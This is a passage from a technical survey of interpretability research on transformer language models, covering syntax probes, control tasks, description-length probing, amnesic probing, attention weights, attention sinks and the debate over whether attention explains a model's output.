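*Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the structural probe with the expected layer to find out whether phrases appear before the skeleton of a sentence, after it or at the same time. The skeleton is the part of the tree that links the main verb to its direct dependents. In "The concert caused a major stir", it links "caused" to "concert" and "stir", while the link between "major" and "stir" is inside a phrase.

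The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. For each layer, it trained a structural probe on a mixture of that layer and all the lower ones, rebuilt the trees, and scored the links inside phrases separately from those in the skeleton. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, phrases appeared in earlier layers than the skeleton for all four types of sentence. In GPT-2, which reads left to right, the two appeared at about the same depth.

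Slobodkin's objection may also apply here, because links inside a phrase are often shorter than links to the main verb, and the experiment doesn't control for the distance between words.

*Derivational Probing* also examined subject-verb agreement, with sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". BERT-base preferred the correct verb form in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. In BERT-base's errors, the skeleton tended to appear too early, before the subject phrase was complete, while in BERT-large's errors it tended to appear too late. The paper concludes that the best time is in between, but this rests on only 16 errors from BERT-base and 17 from BERT-large, with opposite patterns in the two models.

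### Beyond BERT

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what transformers know about grammar. Of the 147 that used probes, 85 per cent recovered grammatical information, though studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Papers that compared layers most often found the strongest results in the middle ones. Graichen and colleagues take this as evidence of gradual, overlapping changes, not separate stages. These findings largely describe BERT and its variants, which account for 58 per cent of all the results.

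The order seems to extend to some aspects of word meaning. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 features that psychologists use to describe words. Features of the word itself peaked in earlier layers than those related to experience and emotion. But the layer where a feature seemed strongest depended heavily on how the researchers extracted the vectors, for example whether they gave the model the word alone or in context.

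A probe's score can fall in the late layers even when the network still holds the information. In Greek, word endings mark who does what, so word order can change without changing the meaning. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) used sentences with varied word order to test three models adapted to Greek, applying probes trained on one layer to the vectors of another. Around layer 22 the probes' weights changed sign, but the grammatical information was still there in a different form.

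### What theory had not predicted

BERT was trained without parse trees, and no theorem about attention predicted that a single matrix would recover more than four-fifths of the links in a sentence's tree, or that 64 to 128 dimensions would be enough. The approximation theorem of Yun and colleagues guarantees that some transformer can represent such trees, but not that BERT would. The clustering theorems describe how token vectors become more alike, but grammar plays no role in them. Im and colleagues derived what a model learns from ordinary text, but only for the start of training and only as associations between words.

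Theory comes closer to explaining why some properties need more layers than others. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that each extra look-up in a chain requires another layer unless the network is much larger. This fits the finding that examples with a longer context have a higher expected layer. But the theorem concerns an artificial task and doesn't determine whether semantic roles should come before coreference in BERT.

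The difference between BERT and GPT-2 is harder to explain. BERT builds phrases first and GPT-2 doesn't, even though they consist of nearly the same blocks, so the cause is probably the direction of attention or the training task. Some of the clustering theorems cover left-to-right attention, but their tokens have no grammar, so the theorems don't predict the order in which the parts of a syntax tree appear.

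## What a successful probe shows

When a probe finds parts of speech in BERT's vectors, it shows that the information is present there, which is almost always true even of a network with random weights. How easy the information is to decode depends on the probe as much as on the vectors. Even if the information is present and easy to decode, BERT may not use it to predict words, and testing whether it does takes a different kind of experiment. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that early studies often wrote of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information without defining these terms precisely.

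### Information that is present

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define presence as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and a vector R it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the vector. If "love" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half, its label has 1 bit of uncertainty. In "greed can blind love" it can only be a noun, so the sentence supplies that whole bit.

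BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone. By the data-processing inequality, computation can't add information, so the vectors can't hold more information about a label than the sentence does. If different sentences always get different vectors, the vectors don't hold less either, because someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. Ignoring rounding, two sentences are extremely unlikely to share the same vectors, so the vectors and the sentence hold the same amount of information about the label.

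This argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies equally to a BERT with random weights. An encrypted copy of the sentence also contains all of its grammatical information, although nobody could read it without the key. The presence of grammatical information in this sense is therefore not evidence that BERT has learned any grammar.

Pimentel's team concluded that researchers who want to measure the information in a representation should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a probe's errors can only make the information look smaller than it is. They trained 50 deep MLPs for each estimate, kept the best one, and compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the grammatical link between two words starts with 4.48 bits of uncertainty. The fastText vectors left 1.00 bits and BERT's left 0.45.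 Pimentel's team consider this gain modest, at 12 per cent of the original uncertainty, though it was the largest in any of their eleven languages. But the percentage understates the contribution of context, because BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText had left.

For parts of speech, BERT did no better than fastText in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while fastText left 0.23. This would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's vector also identifies the word. The team attributed the result to the probes having too little training data to extract everything. So even these probes measured how easily they could extract the information, and the team called for a rigorous definition of that ease.

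### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a way to tell a well-organised set of vectors from a probe that is good at memorising. A control task uses the same sentences and the same set of labels as the real task, but gives each word a random label that it keeps in every sentence. For example:

| Word in context | Real label | Control label |
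|---|---|---|
| "run" in "they run" | verb | adjective |
| "run" in "a long run" | noun | adjective |
| "walk" in "they walk" | verb | preposition |
| "table" in "the table" | noun | verb |

If the vectors of verbs have something in common, a probe can learn one rule that covers both "run" and "walk". No rule covers the control labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for parts of speech on the first layer of ELMo, the older recurrent model:

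| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it memorises far more. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task and reduces memorising considerably. Dropout, which researchers used most often to restrain their probes, didn't reliably help.

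Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe because most words are nearly always used as one part of speech.

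Pimentel's team objected that memorising is a legitimate part of knowing a language, since people have to memorise words too. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) made the more damaging objection that accuracy on a control task, which is supposed to measure the probe alone, also depends on which network the vectors come from. An MLP probe scored 69.6 per cent on a control task with GPT-2's vectors, but 45.7 per cent with vectors from a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Training apparently makes words easier to recognise, so selectivity depends on both the probe's capacity and a property of the vectors.

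One proposed method uses the network as its own probe. It learns a prefix of artificial token vectors which, placed before the sentence, makes GPT-2 output the label as its next token. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the prefix labelled 13.1 per cent of words correctly, hardly better than always choosing the most common label, while the MLP probe reached 47.9 per cent. The prefix therefore seems to learn very little by itself. But its selectivity on the trained GPT-2 was only 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for a linear probe, so a researcher choosing by selectivity would have rejected it. The comparison with random weights is also not quite fair, because a prefix works by steering the network's own computation, and a random network does little useful computation.

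### How many bits the labels take

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease by the effort a probe needs to reach its score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels. They then ask how many bits she must send for Bob to learn all the labels. The better the vectors predict the labels, the fewer bits she needs.

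In one version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob knows nothing at first, so each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far after each block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, the sum covers all later words, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the current probe gives to the right label.

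Suppose each of 1,000 words has one of four labels. The first 100 labels take 2 bits each to encode, or 200 bits. If a probe trained on them gives each right label in the next 100 a probability of 0.5, those take 1 bit each, or 100 bits. If the next probe raises the probability to 0.8, the remaining 800 labels take 0.32 bits each, or about 258. The total is 558 bits, compared with 2,000 without a probe. If the labels were harder to learn from the vectors, the first probe might be no better than guessing and the second might reach only 0.5, for a total of 200 + 200 + 800 = 1,200 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 words might still be equally accurate for both sets of vectors.

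In the other version, Alice sends the probe itself along with the labels, so a complicated probe costs more. The two versions gave similar results. These are the results of the first for parts of speech in ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task (%) | Accuracy, control task (%) | Kilobits, real task | Kilobits, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
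| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the meaningless labels than on the real ones, but the meaningless labels took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the meaningless labels with eight of them, but the description length was longer for those labels with all ten. Description length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. For grammatical links, replacing the weights in ELMo's contextual layers with random ones lowered accuracy only from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent, but lengthened the description from 74 to 106 kilobits.

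Description length is the better measure of ease of decoding, though it doesn't settle which layer is best. In the table, the first layer needs fewer bits than the second, but the second has higher selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies (7.9 points versus 5.6). How easy a layer is to decode depends on the kind of probe, the amount of labelled data and what the researcher counts as effort.

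### Decodable but useless

Information can be easy to decode and still play no part in what a network does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points to a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode the category of an object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one group of networks, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the judgement. When they probed these networks with sentences in both tenses, the probes still identified the tense 78 to 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Probes of networks trained on the same number of ordinary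 pairs scored 80 to 83 per cent.

Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which another method had already trained on a large amount of text. When the networks started with random word vectors, probes identified tense only 61 to 63 per cent of the time. These networks still encoded some information about tense, although it was not useful.

Ravichander and colleagues showed the effect more cleanly with an artificial task, in which networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random in half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it far more often than chance. When the network had fewer hidden units, it did the task equally well but the probe's accuracy dropped, so a network with spare capacity may retain information from its input whether or not the task requires it.

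A small transformer trained on nested brackets gives a similar result for structure. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to use the type of the last bracket still open. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could decode this type, as well as each bracket's nesting depth and the distance between two brackets in the tree, the same two quantities that Hewitt and Manning decoded from BERT. Removing the directions that encode depth and distance had almost no effect on the network's performance, whereas blocking attention to the last open bracket destroyed it. The comparison is a little uneven because the two interventions are different.

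Ravichander tested recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors. The same method would be hard to apply to BERT because it requires training text in which a property such as tense is useless, and almost any grammatical property helps a little in guessing a missing word. For BERT, researchers have to remove the information from the trained network and see how its behavior changes.

### Removing information from BERT

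Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a method called iterative nullspace projection, which works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always choosing the most common label.

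For a probe that reads a single direction *w* of length 1, the second step replaces each vector *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*. Suppose *h* = (2, 1, 7) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product is 2, so the new vector is (2, 1, 7) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 7). Its dot product with *w* is 0, so this probe can no longer use it to distinguish nouns from verbs. If a second probe can still distinguish them along the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0), the next round removes that direction too and leaves (0, 0, 7).

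With more labels, each round removes more directions. For the 12 coarse parts of speech, the method ran for 22 rounds and removed 264 of the 768 directions in BERT-base. Removing that many could damage the network whatever the directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They passed the altered vectors from the last layer to the part of BERT that predicts words. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent.

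| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Types of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
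| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The evidence is good for coarse parts of speech. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for removing random directions. When the team gave BERT the correct part of speech back and retrained the last step, accuracy recovered fully, so the removal had probably not destroyed much else. The evidence is weak for dependency labels, even though removing them lowered accuracy the most, because the method removed all but 30 of the 768 directions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much.

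Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but BERT's last step doesn't need. A probe found the starts of phrases 85 per cent of the time, but removing this information didn't make word prediction any worse. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to word prediction was close to zero, though six are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

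Elazar's team repeated the experiment with the word hidden behind the mask symbol, as in most of BERT's training. Accuracy started at about 57 per cent. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered it to 33, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55. The losses were concentrated in function words. Accuracy on words such as "the" and "a" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34. In place of "and", "of" and "a", BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". In this setting, removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, by about a point, and it did the most harm in the middle layers. BERT may use phrase boundaries there and no longer use them by the final layers.

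Probing also did not always identify the important layers. With the word visible, probes could decode coarse parts of speech from every layer with over 80 per cent accuracy, but removing that information hurt word prediction most in layer 11 of 12, where performance fell by 41 points. This fits badly with Tenney and colleagues' idea, based on where probes succeed, that BERT processes parts of speech early.

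Nullspace projection can remove too little or too much. It removes only information that a linear probe can find, and after projection at an early layer, probes on later layers could often decode the property again, so some of the information must have survived. It can also remove other information that correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence. Accuracy could therefore fall sharply even if BERT doesn't use part of speech itself, or stay the same even if it does.

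### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If models rely on the syntax that probes find, we might expect a model whose vectors give better parse trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3, RoBERTa and T5, but not BERT itself. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. They measured grammatical accuracy with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical detail, and a model gets the pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

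The structural probe's score explained about 5 per cent of the differences in accuracy between models (adjusted R² of 0.049), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). A probe trained to find the word each word depends on explained none of them. Models from which a probe recovered more accurate syntax trees did slightly worse on subject-verb agreement, which should depend on syntax, but this difference was not significant either.

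A syntax probe showed a significant link with only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, the agreement of words such as "himself" with the person they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because a control probe they designed to ignore syntax predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. With so many comparisons, some matches will occur by chance.

A sample of 32 models can miss a weak relationship, but the team also looked at individual sentences, where they had far more data. In four difficult test sets, they checked whether the probe had found the link that matters for the answer, such as the one between "keys" and "are". In three of these sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. Only 8 of the 67 test sets had at least five models with significantly better trees for the pairs they got right than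 for those they got wrong.

This is strong evidence against using a syntax probe's score to predict how grammatical a model's output will be, but weaker evidence about whether models use syntax. The team didn't alter any vectors, and they took each probe from the layer with the best trees, which may not be the layer that matters for the answer. A different measure of decodability may also predict behavior better. Belinkov describes a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which a model's predictions tended to be consistent with the properties that had a shorter description length.

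### Probing in reverse

An ordinary probe may also get a word's part of speech right just by recognising the word. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction. It predicts the network's vectors from known features, such as the word's identity, its part of speech and its depth in the parse tree. The score is the share of the variation in the vectors that the features don't explain. Leaving out one group of features raises the score by the share that only that group explains.

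Suppose that all the features together leave 40 per cent unexplained. Removing the grammatical features raises this to 43 per cent, while removing the word's identity instead raises it to 60. Grammar then contributes 3 percentage points that the other features don't, and word identity contributes 20. If grammar were decodable only because it can be inferred from the word's identity, its separate contribution would be zero.

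In BERT-base, each group of features contributed something the other did not, and word identity contributed more. This is good evidence that BERT's vectors hold grammatical information beyond what the individual words reveal. The relative sizes of the two contributions are less certain because they depend on how richly the researcher describes each group.

An ordinary probe and an encoding probe can give very different impressions of the same model. In a speech model retrained to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds explained almost none of the variation in those layers. The encoding probe is better for comparing features, but neither probe tests whether the model uses them. A feature that explains 1 per cent of the variation may decide the output while another that explains half of it has no effect.

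### When decodable information becomes used

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through eight stages of training. At each stage, Xun compared what a probe could read with what the model's own answers revealed, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination. The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from the first stage, after 1,000 training steps. The largest model's answers started at 0.52 and reached 0.91 only at the end, so the information was easy to decode long before the model could express it.

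Xun also tried to change the answers by adding the probe's direction to the vectors. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, this had no more effect than adding a random direction of the same length. It made the answers worse in four and better in one. Xun concludes that information becomes readable well before it affects the output, but this experiment is weaker evidence for that than the comparison with the answers. At the end of training, the largest model's answers largely reflected the right information, so the model must have been using it in some form, yet adding the probe's direction still had no effect. As Xun acknowledges, the best direction for reading a property is evidently not always one that changes it. The two trends Xun had planned in advance to test, with model size and with training time, were both indeterminate.

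In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a vector down into a few active features from a dictionary, in this case of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer of "True" or "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

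The team then removed features while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. When the team repeated the test, choosing features on one half of the data and testing them on the other, the gap was smaller, at 12 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only features. The probe therefore picked up a mixture of some features that drive the answer and many that affect it much less.

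### What probes are good for

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether information can be decoded from a model's vectors. If a speech model's vectors reveal who is speaking, that is a privacy problem whether or not the model uses the information. Anyone building another system on BERT's vectors also needs to know what that system could easily extract from them, regardless of how the information got there.

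A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If a good probe with plenty of data can't detect a property in a layer, the layers above probably can't easily use it either, at least by similarly simple means. Elazar and colleagues treat an ordinary probe as the first step of their method because, if it detects nothing, there is nothing to remove.

Probes also help researchers decide where to intervene. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features most closely aligned with their probe, only 6 per cent of answers changed. When they chose the 16 by how active each feature was as well as by alignment, removing them changed nearly 18 per cent. The probe narrowed the search from thousands of features to a few, though it didn't identify the cause by itself.

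The structural probe gives good evidence that parse trees are easy to decode from BERT. It is much less certain whether BERT uses anything like a tree when it chooses "are" over "is". Tucker and colleagues, whose work Agarwal's team cites, found that altering the syntactic information identified by a probe could change a model's behaviour in the predicted way, but the effect did not hold consistently across models or probes.

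## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

Attention weights look easier to interpret than token vectors, because researchers can see which tokens a head draws on without training a probe. But even if one of BERT's heads gave "keys" 90 per cent of its weight while updating "are" in the sentence about the cabinet, that would not show that "keys" made BERT choose the plural. The head's output also depends on the value vectors, and BERT's prediction depends on 143 other heads, twelve MLPs and the residual connections.

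### Grammar in single heads

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 heads of BERT-base. On 1,000 Wikipedia passages, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Other heads, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that usually no word gets more than 10 per cent. Their output is roughly an average of the whole passage.

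Clark's team looked for grammar in attention heads by treating each one as a parser that needs no training. A head's prediction for each word is the other word that gets the most weight. The team compared these predictions with the links linguists had drawn in newspaper sentences, checking the links in both directions. The baseline was the best fixed rule for each type of link, such as "always pick the next word".

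| Link | Example | Best head (%) | Best fixed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | "the", "table" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and verb | "man", "bites" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive and noun | "her", "book" | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition and its object | "to", "cabinet" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun and the noun it modifies | "film", "reviews" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject and verb | "dog", "bites" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
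| All links | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The results for determiners and direct objects are striking because nobody trained these heads on parse trees. The result for nouns that modify nouns means little, since choosing the best of 144 heads could easily produce a lead of 0.2 points by chance. No head does well on grammar as a whole. For subjects and verbs, the link that matters in the cabinet sentence, even the best head is wrong about four times in ten.

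One head also links expressions that refer to the same thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for always choosing the nearest mention and 69 per cent for a system of hand-written rules.

### Combining the heads

Since different heads specialise in different links, Clark's team trained a probe on all of them together. For each word j, it gives every other word i a probability of being the word that j depends on, in proportion to

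exp(Σₖ (wₖαᵢⱼᵏ + uₖαⱼᵢᵏ))

Here αᵢⱼᵏ is the weight that head k puts on word j when it updates word i. The probe learns only the numbers wₖ and uₖ, two for each head. In a second version, these numbers depend on the two words' GloVe vectors, which are fixed and come from a separate method. For "the" and "cat", this version can rely mainly on the head that links determiners to nouns.

| Information available | Correct links (%) |
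|---|---|
| None: always pick the next word | 26 |
| Attention maps from a BERT with random weights, plus word vectors | 30 |
| Word vectors and the distance between words | 58 |
| BERT's attention maps | 61 |
| BERT's attention maps, plus word vectors | 77 |

The random-weights control kept BERT's trained word and position vectors but replaced all its other weights with random ones. It scored 30 per cent, which shows that the probe can't build trees from just any attention maps. A small network that used only word vectors and distances, without BERT, set a higher baseline of 58 per cent, and BERT's maps beat it by 19 points. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe scored about 80 per cent on BERT's token vectors, but it ignores the direction of each link, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

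This probe also doesn't show whether BERT uses the information. Clark's team wanted to know what BERT had learned about language, and considered a head that tracks a grammatical link an important finding even if BERT doesn't always use it in a later task.

### Attention to the separator

BERT's input includes a separator token after each of its two passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to these two tokens, whereas an even spread over 128 tokens would give them a combined 1.6 per cent.

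When heads update a separator, they put more than 90 per cent of their weight on the separators themselves. If separators collected a summary of each passage for other heads to use, we would expect that weight to be spread over the whole passage. Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply to the current word. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing.

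To test this idea, the team measured the gradient of BERT's loss with respect to each attention weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes heavy, the gradients for that attention become very small. This is good evidence that the separator adds little to the output. But the gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, and a head's weights must sum to 1. Taking 0.3 away from the separator adds 0.3 to the other tokens, which could change the output a great deal. Attention to the separator may therefore matter because it keeps weight off the other tokens.

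### A weight and the vector it multiplies

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how a heavily weighted token can contribute so little. A head's output for token i is

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after multiplication by the output matrix. Suppose the separator has a weight of 0.8 and its f has length 0.1, while "keys" has a weight of 0.2 and its f has length 2. The separator then contributes a vector of length 0.08 and "keys" one of length 0.4. The word contributes five times as much with a quarter of the weight.

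This also explains the small gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to αᵢⱼ is the dot product of f(xⱼ) and the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output, so it tends to be small when f(xⱼ) is short.

In BERT-base, Kobayashi's team found that separators receiving more attention weight tended to have shorter vectors f (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero for ordinary words. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through their vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight.

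Attention maps match words to their translations more accurately when they include the vectors that the weights multiply. In a German-to-English transformer, Kobayashi's team matched each English word to the German word with the most attention, then compared the matches with those made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent using weights alone and 25.0 per cent using the length of weight times vector. Two older programs designed for this task had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 per cent.

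A vector's length still leaves out its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a short vector may matter a lot if later layers are sensitive to its direction.

### Attention sinks

In left-to-right language models, the first token often receives much of the attention, as the separator does in BERT. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues of a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention, and 83 per cent in one layer. Xiao and colleagues, who named such tokens attention sinks, found that a model processing a continuous stream of text breaks down if it discards the first few tokens from memory.

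*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the paper's task, the model must output the average of the tokens so far when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. The attention weights at an ordinary position add up to 1, so the output can be zero only if the weight falls on tokens whose value vectors are zero or cancel out. The ordinary tokens can't all have value vectors of zero, because the model must use their contents at the trigger, and those contents are random, so they can't be relied on to cancel out. The start token has no content, so it is the only token that can reliably take the weight.

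For a single layer, Ran-Milo proved that as the error shrinks, the weight on the start token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger. With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. The sink is unnecessary if the model replaces softmax with ReLU, which doesn't make the weights add up to 1. As predicted, small trained models had strong sinks with softmax and none with ReLU.

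Some heads in real language models behave much as this task requires. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on ordinary prose. These examples make the theorem a convincing explanation for such heads, but they don't show that such heads account for most of the attention that first tokens receive.

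Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, attribute sinks mainly to the size of the heads and the lengths of the training texts. In Llama and Qwen models, an early MLP gives a few tokens, often the same ones that become sinks, enormous values in a few coordinates. Layer normalisation then turns these tokens into almost the same vector whatever the text, which heads can reliably attend to. When Sun's team removed the enormous values by changing the normalisation, the sinks remained. They also report that models without strong sinks can predict text just as well. This is compatible with Ran-Milo's theorem if the altered models can switch a head off in other ways, or don't need to switch it off completely.

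Softmax may not be the only cause of attention sinks. Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba, a type of language model without softmax attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that Mamba does have sinks, which get stronger with depth. The disagreement may be partly about measurement, because Mamba has no ordinary attention weights and the 2026 paper uses an adapted version of the usual measure on a substitute for them.

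Evidence from diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, supports the idea of a resting place. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that their sinks move around and often fall on meaningless tokens such as spaces, and that giving the models one fixed sink token improved performance. But *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that handle images and text, cites a recent argument that the sink holds information about the whole input and affects what the model writes. Researchers therefore can't safely ignore the weight on a sink without checking what its vector contributes.

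### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain a model's output. The weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and substantially different weights should produce a different output. If those different weights produce the same output instead, they explain it equally well.

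The experiments mainly used recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, followed by one attention layer that averages the resulting vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news stories, answering questions and finding diagnoses in hospital notes.

"Attention is not Explanation" tests whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance. It compares them with gradients and with the change in output when a word is deleted. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between attention and gradients in recurrent models ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks. It was higher, at 0.48 to 0.84, for simple models that process each word separately before averaging. A likely reason for the difference is that recurrent layers mix words together before attention acts, so the vector at one word's position can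 hold information about another.

For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. The weights they found were often almost as different as they could be. For one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the prediction was essentially the same. In many cases, randomly shuffling the original weights also changed the output very little. The main exception was the diabetes task, where a few words in the notes revealed the diagnosis, and moving attention off them did change a positive prediction.

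A simplified example shows why such alternatives are easy to find. Suppose the network scores three word vectors at −4, −2 and −3, and its prediction depends only on their weighted average. Weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 give an average of −3, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. A typical film review in the data has 179 tokens, each with its own weight. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 leaves 178 free to vary, and fixing the prediction still leaves 177.

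### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on the first condition convincing but objected to the second. A network computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any single trained model would produce all the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

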